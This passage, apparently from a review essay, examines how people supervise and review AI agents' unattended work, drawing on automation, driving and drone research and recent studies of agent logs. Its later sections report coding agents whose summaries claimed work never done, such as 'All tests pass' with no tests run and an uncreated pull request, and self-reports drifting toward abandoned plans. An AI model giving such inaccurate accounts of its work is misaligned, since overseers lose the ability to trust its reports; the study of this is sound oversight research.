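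Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice. In this experiment, a valve in the plant stuck while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Software that helps people manage faults may well help them manage a stuck valve. They also objected that the test of situation awareness covered which plant readings mattered but not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

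The objection about the valve is strong when applied to AI agents, because a reviewer is looking for the agent's own mistakes. The nuclear experiment therefore offers little reassurance about delegation. But the meta-analysis isn't strong evidence about professionals either, and many people who review agents' work are professionals in the relevant field. Wickens and colleagues themselves treat the effect in real workplaces as an open question.

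### Why not watch the whole time?

People may judge work better when they have followed it, but Bainbridge argued that they can't keep following it for long. In Norman Mackworth's studies from around 1950, the classic demonstration of the vigilance decrement, volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported its rare double jumps. Bainbridge concluded from these studies that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The display therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working.

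Drivers of partly automated cars are supposed to watch the road while the car steers and brakes. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often once the system was on.

Mackworth's dial was hard to watch because hardly anything happened, but an agent may act too fast to follow. If the hospital agent finishes its 400 steps in ten minutes, the analyst has 1.5 seconds for each, which is too little time for even an alert analyst to decide whether deleting incomplete records will distort a forecast. Slowing the agent down would give the analyst time to think, but they would then have to spend the evening watching it, and they delegated the work to keep the evening free.

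### Taking back the wheel

Automated driving has produced by far the most research on returning to a machine's work. In the relevant systems, the driver may read or watch a film until the car reaches its limits and asks them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time is measured from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. It averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages under particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

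Many of the studies compared two conditions that differed in one respect, which gives the fairest estimate of each factor's effect:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
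| Being able to see the request coming | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, for foreseeable requests and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.

In the first row, surprisingly, having more time made drivers slower to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and settles into the seat before taking the wheel. Drivers can therefore take over slowly because they are being careful, or quickly because they are in trouble. Similarly, a firm that judges reviewers of an agent's work by how quickly they clear the queue may be rewarding those who don't examine the work.

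Handheld devices slow drivers down partly because they have to put the device away and move their arms, which has no real counterpart in reviewing a spreadsheet. The benefit of practice is more relevant. Drivers were a second faster the second time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training them rather than inventing new kinds of alert. Practice could help reviewers too, although they would need to practise finding errors.

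Zhang and colleagues thought the length of the automated drive was likely to matter, but they did not include it as a factor because it was not recorded in many of the studies. The largest collection of evidence on takeover therefore can't be used to determine whether time away makes people worse at taking over.

### An hour at the back of the film

Fewer experiments vary the time away. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (2019), Jacobé de Naurois, Bourdin and colleagues put thirty people through three automated drives in a moving simulator, lasting 10, 60 and then 10 minutes. The participants watched a film of their choice throughout, and each drive ended with a request to take over. After the 60-minute drive, they were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply. The researchers concluded that several short automated periods would be better than one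 long one.

This experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of elapsed time. To steer safely round an obstacle, drivers need to know where the other cars are now, not what happened earlier in the drive, so an hour of automated driving leaves them with no more to check than ten minutes does. They still performed worse after the longer absence, and drowsiness is a likely reason.

The experiment suggests that a person's state when they return matters, and that it depends on how they spent the time away. The result can't be applied directly to agents, because someone who delegates an analysis and goes to a meeting won't necessarily come back sleepy, and someone who goes home to bed may come back fresher. An analyst who opens the results at the end of a long shift might do worse than one who waits until morning.

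*Automation aftereffects*, a test-track experiment, gives some reason to be careful about the simulator findings. Seventeen drivers followed another car towards a roadworks zone twice while driving by hand, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one. The request to take over came before the car ahead changed lane and revealed the roadworks. Every driver switched the automation off after both the short and the long period. With so few drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on their driving afterwards, and the early warning made the task easier than a surprise would have.

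### Taking over quickly and taking over well

Newer research focuses on the quality of a takeover rather than its speed, but researchers disagree about what quality is. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 different indicators, with no generally accepted standard. One group counted a large safety margin before a possible collision as a sign of a good takeover. Another objected that drivers often get that margin by braking hard, which is uncomfortable. Liang and colleagues warn that such differences can lead researchers to opposite conclusions.

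They divide the time a driver gets into two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The buffer is the time left to deal with the situation after the driver has taken control. Across the studies with usable figures, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the time budgets that researchers recommended left a further 6 seconds as a buffer.

One experiment in the review illustrates why. With a budget of 3 seconds, drivers took 2.07 seconds to take over and had less than one second left. With 15 seconds, they took only about a second longer (3.08 seconds) and had almost 12 seconds left. Researchers often use a budget of 7 seconds, though one of the studies that tested it found that drivers still had low situation awareness.

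Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U in which results improve as drivers get more time to take over than they need, then get worse when they get far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is a qualitative summary of many dissimilar studies, so it has no agreed peak. It describes the effect of how early the warning comes, not of how long the driver was away beforehand.

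### What a driver gets that a reviewer doesn't

A takeover request alerts the driver that the car can't go on alone, and roughly when the trouble will arrive. The hospital agent reports that the forecast is ready whether or not it has deleted 2,000 patients from the data, so the analyst has to suspect that something is wrong before they can correct it. Most takeover experiments skip this stage, so they probably underestimate how hard it is to return to a machine's work and find errors that trigger no alert.

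The driver can also see most of what they need through the windscreen. A stationary car in the lane is dangerous whatever the automation was doing five minutes ago. But the deletion isn't visible in the analyst's finished table, because there is nothing wrong with the records that remain.

Reviewers may have more time than drivers to catch up after an absence. A driver who needs twenty seconds to understand the road may already have crashed, while an analyst can take an hour over the forecast if the staffing office can wait. The driving research measures how much understanding people can recover in seconds, but a reviewer may be able to recover all of it by reading for long enough. A large effect on takeover time therefore doesn't imply an equally large effect on errors missed in a review. Driving simulator studies can't show whether reviewers actually take the time they need.

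Some delegated tasks are more like driving. If an agent asks for help while moving money between accounts or changing a live website, its user has to act while the situation is still changing, and needs to know quickly what the current state is and how the agent got there. Reviewing a report that has sat in a folder overnight is more like a plant operator studying the process before a shift.

### Looking after several drones

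Directing several drones more closely resembles running several agents. While operators deal with one drone, the others carry on, and they spend their time away from each drone working on another. Resuming is harder after this kind of absence than after watching a film, since people in the interruption experiments resumed more slowly after demanding tasks than after a blank screen.

Evidence on how much drones should do by themselves is limited. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 critique includes two experiments from the lumberjack meta-analysis in which military personnel supervised drones. Routine performance got worse as automation increased in one experiment, contrary to the prediction, and didn't change in the other. Neither experiment found an effect on situation awareness.

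In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell studied how long drones wait for their operator. A drone that needs a new instruction may have to wait because the operator is still working out what another drone is doing, because several other drones are in the queue, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They call this last delay waiting time from a loss of situation awareness, and it was the largest source of waiting in their simulation.

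Including all the waiting lowered the predicted number of drones that one person could manage by up to 67%. In a highly automated arrangement, drones went ahead unless the operator objected, which should have removed most of the queueing and most of the routine instructions. Lost situation awareness alone still cut the predicted number by 36%.

The equivalent for an AI agent is a run that finishes, or stops to ask a question, while the user is absorbed in another run. Notifications can shorten this wait, but a user with six agents may get so many that they start ignoring them, and an agent that has misunderstood its task has no reason to send one.

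### Replay or a list of changes

An operator who returns to a screen full of moving objects has to find out what changed in the meantime. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared the obvious aid, a recording, with a change log. People monitored aircraft on a display and were sometimes called away. When they returned, some could replay what they had missed at high speed. Others had the log, a table in which software listed the significant changes, so they could go straight to the aircraft concerned.

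The log was a better aid than replay, whose usefulness is described as "beguiling" in the paper's subtitle. People watching a replay have to sit through everything, including long stretches in which nothing important happened, and they still have to notice the changes themselves. Meanwhile, the real aircraft keep moving, so the time spent catching up creates a new gap.

Designers have since tried to combine the two. Scott and colleagues in 2006, and later Sasangohar and colleagues, built aids for drone supervisors around a record of past events. Returning supervisors could go directly to a particular event without watching everything they had missed.

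Replay has one fewer drawback when the agent has finished its run, because nothing changes while the analyst reviews it. But replaying 400 steps at five seconds each would still take 33 minutes, and the analyst could still miss the deletion at step 12. A log that listed "records: 10,000 before, 8,000 after" would show the deletion in one line.

But a change log's usefulness depends on its rule for what counts as significant. For aircraft, designers can specify in advance that a change of course or altitude matters. For an analysis, software can easily count rows and list edited files. It would be harder for it to detect that the agent had used a reasonable-looking definition of "returned within a month" that the hospital doesn't use. That error is in how the agent read the request, so it wouldn't appear as a sudden change in any file.

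### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this with a measure named fan-out. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person then needs to check it and set it going again. The number of machines one person can keep busy is at most

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

If an agent works unattended for 30 minutes and each review takes 10, one person can supervise four agents (a fan-out of 40/10). The person reviews them in turn, and the first is ready for review again when they finish the fourth.

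If the person also needs five minutes to remember what each agent was supposed to do and check its progress, interaction time rises to 15 minutes and fan-out falls to 45/15, or 3, which is one fewer agent than before. That figure is still optimistic, because it leaves no time for breaks and assumes that no two agents need attention at once.

It might seem that longer runs would solve the problem. If neglect time grew to five hours and reviews still took 10 minutes, one person could supervise 31 agents. But a longer run usually leaves more unobserved work to check. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a review takes four minutes plus a fifth of the time the agent worked:

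| Length of run | Review time | Fan-out | Fan-out with 5 extra minutes to reorient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 hour | 16 minutes | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 hours | 64 minutes | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 15 hours | 184 minutes | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Under this assumption, fan-out can't exceed 6, however long the runs become. The five minutes of reorientation use up a quarter of the person's capacity on half-hour runs and almost none of it on overnight ones. In the memory-for-goals model, forgetting slows over time, so reorientation shouldn't take vastly longer after fifteen hours than after one. On long runs, then, the amount of work to check would limit a reviewer much more than the time needed to remember the request.

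The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Automated tests might keep reviews short even for very long runs. If an agent makes many connected decisions, however, doubling its running time might more than double the checking needed, and longer runs would eventually reduce fan-out.

Fan-out also measures only how many agents a person can keep working. If a supervisor cuts the review of each half-hour run from ten minutes to two, fan-out rises from 4 to 16, even if they miss every error.

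## What must a reviewer reconstruct when a run is over?

A reviewer who was away during the run has to recover its purpose, the choices the agent made, the options it dropped, the outputs, and the links between them before judging whether the result is any good. A supervisor who cuts a review from ten minutes to two has to leave something out, and how much that matters depends on what the other eight minutes were for.

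*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts this material into three linked levels: the goal, the agent's decisions, and its "artifacts" (everything it produced or collected). The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, studied people who give agents hours of work and come back to a finished run. Their situation is closer to the hospital analyst's than those in the experiments on interruptions, drivers or drones.

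### Working back from the forecast

The analyst can easily find the request they typed, but it gives only part of the goal. They also need to remember that the forecast is for planning beds, so the patients most likely to return matter most. Deleting incomplete records is a serious mistake in a bed forecast, though it might be harmless in a quick test of the software. The analyst therefore can't tell which of the 400 steps deserve attention until they remember the purpose.

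The reviewer must next reconstruct the agent's choices. Some are strategic, such as basing the forecast on one average return rate for the whole hospital. Others are implementation details, like the deletion at step 12, and these can look too technical to matter.

Options the agent didn't take are harder to recover because they leave no output. For example, the agent could have kept every record with a known return date and ignored gaps in the other columns. The finished table looks the same whether the agent rejected this option or never considered it. The log may mention the option if the agent considered it, but otherwise will have no record of it.

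Finally, the analyst has to trace the outputs back to the choices behind them. The forecast comes from the 10% return rate, which comes from the records left after step 12. This chain is short for anyone who knows where each number came from, but a research agent can leave well over a hundred outputs to trace.

### Runs of up to 19 hours

Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. Four of them show the range of times:

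| Interviewee's field | Typical run | Time to make sense of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and neuroscience | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes–1 hour |
| Language processing | 30 minutes–4 hours | 1–2 hours |
| Machine learning systems | 1–8 hours | 30 minutes–2 hours |
| Computational neuroscience | 4 to over 19 hours | Over 2 hours |

The shortest runs took longer to review than to carry out. Review time seems to grow much more slowly than running time, though these are people's own estimates and the "over 2 hours" category has no upper limit. This may be because long runs consist largely of waiting for experiments to finish. A more worrying possibility is that people read a smaller share of longer runs. The interviews don't show which explanation is correct.

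All 12 users had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set a sampling limit to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong "if" statement had invalidated an entire experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found an implementation error that affected the result. Luck or expertise exposed the first two errors, so similar ones have probably gone unnoticed.

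The interviewees delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question. One agent sometimes laid out its options with reasons, and its user took the top recommendation about 80% of the time. The user may have been exercising sound judgment or just choosing the easiest option.

### The same log, drawn as a tree

Suh and colleagues responded by building Atlas, software that draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and why. The user can also arrange the outputs as a list, a timeline, topic clusters, a table, a plot on two scales or a graph of their connections. They can jump from any output to the turn that produced it.

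Fourteen researchers tested Atlas. Each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent investigated both unattended. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and left about 170 outputs, four fifths of them papers the agent had found. Participants reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a file viewer, with the order balanced across the group. They had 20 minutes for six tasks, such as finding a decision they would have made differently and working out how two outputs related to the goal.

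| Median rating | Chat and file viewer | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1–7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1–7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0–20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

Both interfaces held the same kinds of information. The ordinary chat included the agent's full account of its work, including the directions it had put off or ruled out, and participants could ask the agent for summaries or diagrams. They still struggled to find those directions by scrolling. No participant had watched either run, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference. Atlas seems to have helped by making the record easier to read.

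However, these are ratings. Nobody counted how many errors participants caught, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish more accurate checking. A tidy map could make people feel they understand a run without helping them find its mistakes. On the decision scale, participants also rated whether they could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued. The tree labels those directions, so some of the improvement was close to guaranteed. The runs in the ordinary workspace also happened to have more outputs, 190 on average compared with 151, which may have made that workspace feel harder to use.

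Participants' ratings of how well they could connect the work to the research question improved less, and five people gave both interfaces the same score. Some found the interfaces equally useful for deciding whether findings answered the question or contradicted each other. They still had to read the documents and make a scientific judgment.

Such a tree can reveal only so much because it relies on notes that the agent writes as it works. The agent had instructions to list the alternatives it was putting off or ruling out. A sampling limit of 20, or a deletion that the agent treated as routine cleaning, would probably not appear as a branch.

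Six participants went on to use Atlas for about a week. One gathered from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. But most participants stayed in the chat and didn't discover the different views of the outputs on their own.

### Skimming, spot checks and trust

Before the comparison, the 14 researchers described how they normally review a run. Thirteen skim and focus on what looks important, and 12 ask the agent follow-up questions. Only two read the outputs from beginning to end, and only seven compare the results with the original goal.

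In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found similar habits in interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers often took the plan they had agreed with the agent as an accurate account of what it did. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought it looked legitimate, and shipped it.

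A reviewer using any of these shortcuts could miss the hospital error. A plan to "clean the data, compute the rate, make the forecast" would match what the agent did. The program ran, the table looks normal, and an analyst new to hospital records might assume that dropping incomplete ones is standard.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair when there is too much to read. One developer still read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. However, the interviews can't show which errors each shortcut misses, and a reviewer would need to know that to choose what to skip.

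The developers mostly delegated small, quick tasks but still found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After asking the agent for a correction, a developer might also have to review everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts of the code. A reviewer may therefore have to reconstruct the context more than once.

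People can lose track of a run even while sitting in front of it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) asked four software engineers to use a coding agent to create a script that finds and copies data in Excel files. The engineers concentrated while planning with the agent, but their attention dropped once it started producing pages of text, and two looked around the room. Afterwards they mostly checked the Excel file and neglected the code that had produced it.

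The engineers then answered questions without going back to the code. None of the four could correctly say how many functions it had, and only two understood what the first function did. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, and nobody needs to know the number of functions to approve a script. But the questions came immediately after the task, so a long wait can't explain the poor answers. Much of what the engineers couldn't report was probably never in their memory, as with step 12 for the analyst.

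### What a written record saves

Researchers can measure the work of reconstruction separately from human forgetting by having another agent take over a task. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compared AI successors that continued an interrupted programming task from the same files, with or without a record of the earlier work. Compared with the files alone, the full record cut the median number of events in the successor's run by 57 to 59%, and notes cut it by 20 to 46%. Successors with a record also solved more tasks, but that gain was smaller and less consistent.

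The size of the saving suggests that rediscovering what a predecessor did takes a lot of work. This doesn't mean people should get the full record too, because a model can read a long log within seconds, while a person handed 400 steps may well do better with good notes. The gain in solved tasks was also modest, so making reconstruction easier may not improve reviews as much as it reduces the work.

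### Deciding in advance what would count as right

A reviewer can have less to reconstruct if they write down, before starting the agent, how they will recognise a good result. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and analysed 102 Reddit discussion threads. Developers wrote down success criteria and what the agent must not do. One described a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could edit, the expected behaviour, and what the agent had to leave alone. Another began each review by checking how many of the agreed acceptance tests passed, then tried the feature by hand.

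At six in the evening, the hospital analyst could have told the agent to report how many records it started and finished with, and to explain any difference. In the morning, they would see 10,000 and 8,000 without having to search the log or remember why the counts mattered. But the analyst has to think of missing records beforehand. Some gaps between intention and result become visible only at review, and one of Park's developers said that a plan can't capture everything they intend.

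Several researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed had made their own aids. One kept research objectives and preferences about analysis in a file named "mission.md", which preserved the purpose of the work, and told the agent to consult it during every review. Another built a task graph, a diagram that linked each task to the specification it came from. A graph like this would save the analyst from having to trace those connections back from the forecast.

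Neither study compared people who used these practices with people who didn't. Some developers on Reddit said good planning let agents work for days and return clean code, but those are personal accounts, and it is hard to know how closely anyone checked the code.

### A place to come back to

Software can keep the context together as well. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, propose that an agent should maintain a permanent record of each task:

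$$T_i = \langle G, C, S, A, H \rangle$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $C$ the constraints, $S$ the current state, $A$ the actions available to the user, and $H$ the history of what the agent has done. A user who returns for a few seconds can read the state, use a control such as "pause", or revise the goal in words. A prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen.

Jin and colleagues report no user study. Their examples include background music, a countdown and share prices, for which the current state is nearly all the user needs. Someone who wants to know whether the music is playing doesn't need to know how the agent found it. In the hospital forecast, the error is in the history, so a "finished" label would be little help. Keeping 400 steps in $H$ lets the analyst look them up but doesn't make them quicker to read.

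Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, distinguish finding a task again from recovering its context. In their example, a user asks an agent to keep line breaks in both a worksheet's preview and its exported PDF. An hour later, the agent reports that it has finished but has fixed only the preview. The user can find the right window at once and still miss the problem unless they remember or reread the request and compare it with the change.

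Hapuarachchi and Edwards's software gives each project its own room, either in the game Minecraft or in a programming tool, in the hope that the familiar place will remind users what they meant to do there. In the memory-for-goals model, the room could serve as a cue because the user saw it before leaving. Hapuarachchi and Edwards haven't yet tested the idea on other people, and they warn that a familiar room may make users feel they understand work they haven't checked.

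In one proposed experiment, participants would return to several small projects after a short break and again the next day. A return would count as correct only if the participant could state the original goal, explain what had changed, and give the agent a suitable next instruction. This would measure context reconstruction much more directly than asking people how well they think they understand a run.

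### Staying involved for a minute or two

When a run is short, the user can avoid much of the reconstruction by staying involved. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waits of seconds to minutes. Most of them often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions, but they felt they were wasting time and found its log hard to follow. When they switched to something else, they sometimes spent longer on it than they had intended.

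The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the agent has made without instructions from the user, along with ideas worth exploring. Users can ask Sidecar questions without interrupting the agent. Sixteen people did one task with the panel and a similar one without it, either building a small web tool or making short videos. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

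Participants spent 13% of the waiting time away from the agent's tab with the Sidecar panel and 35% without it. Their median rating for involvement in the agent's work, on a seven-point scale, was 5.0 with the panel and 3.5 without it. The panel also took effort to use, and the rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0.

Six participants described noticing unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game it was building and stepped in. Without the panel, the same participant had understood the agent's work only when they saw the result. This is encouraging, and unlike the work on written criteria, Calm Agent and Omo, it comes from a controlled comparison. But Pu and colleagues didn't measure how accurately people reviewed the finished work or how many bad decisions they missed. Five participants also attributed their engagement partly to novelty, so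 it may fade.

A list of decisions is useful only if it matches what the user wants to judge. One designer wanted to know where the agent had got the font and spacing, but she saw notes about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to it. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, so they could easily overlook a decision missing from the panel.

Sidecar showed 54 decisions over 63 waits. At that rate, a one-hour run would produce very roughly 40, and an analyst who stayed all evening to read them would lose much of the benefit of delegating the work. The panel suits waits of a few minutes. For an overnight run, software could save the same kind of list for the morning, with the deletion of 2,000 records near the top, but it would have to pick out the few decisions that belonged there from several hundred.

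## How much of a run does the agent's own summary tell the reviewer?

Without such a list, a user returning to a finished run usually starts with the self-report. The drivers and drone operators in the older research had instruments that engineers designed to show what the machine was doing. A self-report is text from the same model that did the work, and usually nobody has specified what it must contain.

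A reviewer can compare the agent's summary with its stated plan and the log of its actions. Agents often state a plan before or during the work, and the software that runs the agent, not the model, logs every action automatically. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the three records in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command.

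Prose can't be matched directly with tool calls, so they sorted every planned step, action and claim into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising the work, and other. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, extracted the planned steps and claims from the agents' prose.

### A run of ten actions

Suppose the hospital agent had needed only ten actions (R is reading, W writing, E executing and N using the network):

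| Record | Contents, in order | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the table; write a script; run it; download last year's published return rate to compare | R W E N |
| Log | Read the table; read the guide to its columns; write a script; run it, until it stops at an empty column; edit it to delete incomplete records; run it again; read the output; write a forecasting script; run that; write the final table | R R W E W E R W E W |
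| Self-report | Read the table; wrote a script; ran it; downloaded last year's rate to compare | R W E N |

Omission is the share of the log that no claim refers to:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

Three of the four claims match an action, so omission is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The fourth claim describes a download that never happened, and no claim refers to the deletion.

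To measure recoverability, the researchers gave a model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action that the text implied. They then scored the list against the log:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{actions listed} + \text{actions in the log}}$$

From this self-report, the model would list one action of each of the four types. Three match, for a score of 6/14, or 0.43. Only the types count, so "write" earns credit even if the reader doesn't know what the agent wrote.

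### Four claims about 59 actions

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so the self-reports referred to about 9% of the actions. Recoverability averaged 0.20. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report had four claims.

These numbers mostly measure how short the self-reports are. Each claim can match at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%, however well the agent chose them. If the agent truthfully claims to have updated all the tests, that counts as one action even if it took twenty edits. Recoverability has a similar ceiling, since a list of four correct actions scores only 0.13 against a log of 59. A list with no mistakes would score 0.20 by covering just 11% of the actions, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe their 0.20 as about a fifth of the log.

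The comparison may also understate how much the agents reported. It compares the last message of a session with every action in the session, but the developer may have given several instructions and read a reply to each. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed many of the same sessions and found that developers using Claude Code, the agent in 83% of SWE-chat, typically sent five messages per session. The agents probably reported some of the work missing from the last message in earlier replies.

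A self-report covers a smaller share of a run if the agent does more unobserved work and the report doesn't grow to match. Four claims about a run of 400 actions would cover at most 1% of it. Elapsed time alone doesn't reduce coverage, since the analyst would find the same text at ten past six as at nine the next morning.

### Which omissions matter

Any usable summary leaves out most of the steps, and reporting one action in eleven would be enough if it were the right one. In the ten-action example, the agent could have written only that it had deleted 2,000 of the 10,000 records because they had gaps. The analyst would see the problem at once, but omission would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 because the measure gives that deletion the same weight as opening the guide to the columns.

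A more useful study would mark the consequential actions in each log and count how many the agent reported. Researchers could start with the SWE-chat data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents, but they don't report how many the agents disclosed.

Sorting a summary's claims by kind helps a reviewer decide what to check. About 63% of the claims were action claims, such as having edited a file, and 32% were outcome claims, such as having fixed a bug. The remaining 5% were about things the agent had not done. A reviewer can check an action claim by finding the matching entry in the log. For an outcome claim, the log can only show whether the agent did anything that would have established the outcome.

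An agent's summary sometimes reports work that the agent didn't do. One agent ended its session with "All tests pass." Its log had twelve actions, and every command among them was a text search through the test files, so no test had run. Another agent claimed to have created a pull request with a particular number. According to its log, it had inspected the results of an automated build and read configuration files, but had never issued the command that creates a pull request. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agent may have assumed the work was in that state and then described it as if it had observed it, rather than inventing the claim from nothing.

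They suggest that interfaces should link each outcome claim to the action that verified it and mark any claim that no action verified, though whether better displays help people find more errors is a separate question. This would have exposed the missing tests. It would help less with the hospital forecast, because the script did run and output 10%, so the log supports the claim even though the rate came from the wrong set of patients.

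### A model as claim checker

How often are the claims false? The study tried to answer this and failed, which its text reports openly. Simple rules could match a claim that named a file or a command. For about half of the claims, a language model had to decide whether anything in the log supported them. The researchers then judged 99 of those claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts:

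| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Since the model called 66 of the 99 supported and the hand coding 36, they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond that, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} = 0.185$$

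The checking model caught only 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (41%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 supported ones (19%). It was far too inaccurate to rely on, and most of its errors favoured the agent. A stronger model might do better, but a user who asks a second model to check the first one's self-report should test the checker before trusting it.

This checker found no support in the log for 35.3% of all claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude nothing from this figure, except that it is probably too low because the checker is lenient. In the hand-coded sample, 64% of claims were unsupported, but that figure doesn't represent self-reports in general. The sample contained only claims that the rules couldn't settle, and the researchers drew it to cover each kind of verdict.

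The checker's leniency is less of a problem for the omission figure. If the checker matched claims to actions too generously, the self-reports mentioned even fewer than one in eleven actions.

### Do self-reports drift toward the plan?

The other half of the study asks what happens to the self-report when the agent doesn't do what it planned. Divergence measures the departure:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P, L)}{|P|}$$

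$P$ is the plan, $L$ is the log and $|P|$ is the number of planned steps. $LCS$ is the length of the longest sequence of action types that occurs in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. In the ten-action example, reading, writing and executing occur in both, but the download doesn't, so divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25.

The repair index compares the self-report, $R$, with the plan and with the log:

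$$\text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R, L)}{|R|}$$

The index is positive when the self-report resembles the plan more than the work. In the example, the self-report repeats the plan exactly, including the download that never happened, so the index is 4/4 − 3/4, or 0.25.

Only 2,646 sessions had both a log and a plan the researchers could extract. In these, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28% of what they planned. The repair index had a median of zero and was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so self-reports didn't lean toward the plan in general. But the index rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its self-report drifts back toward the plan.

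This would be a problem for the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who often treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of the work. The agent's self-report would seem to confirm that assumption in exactly the sessions where it was wrong.

However, the formulas guarantee part of the correlation. If divergence is zero, the whole plan occurs in the log in order. Anything the self-report shares with the plan it then also shares with the log, and the repair index can't be positive. More generally, each planned step missing from the log can raise the self-report's match with the plan above its match with the log by at most one, so

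$$\text{repair} \le \text{divergence} \times \frac{|P|}{|R|}$$

At the medians of six planned steps and four claims, the index can't exceed 0.25 when one step is missing from the log, but it can reach 0.75 when three are. The researchers found that 95% of the effect remained after they controlled for the lengths of all three records, but this control doesn't remove the limit that the number of missing steps places on the index.

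The way actions were sorted into types could add to the problem. In the session where no tests ran, text searches counted as executing commands, but an agent might well describe a search as reading. That mismatch would raise both divergence and the repair index, even if the self-report were accurate. Shuffling the self-reports among sessions and recalculating the correlation would show how much of it is built in. Until somebody does this, drift toward the plan is plausible but has weaker support than a correlation of 0.55 would normally give it.

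### Departures from the plan and later corrections

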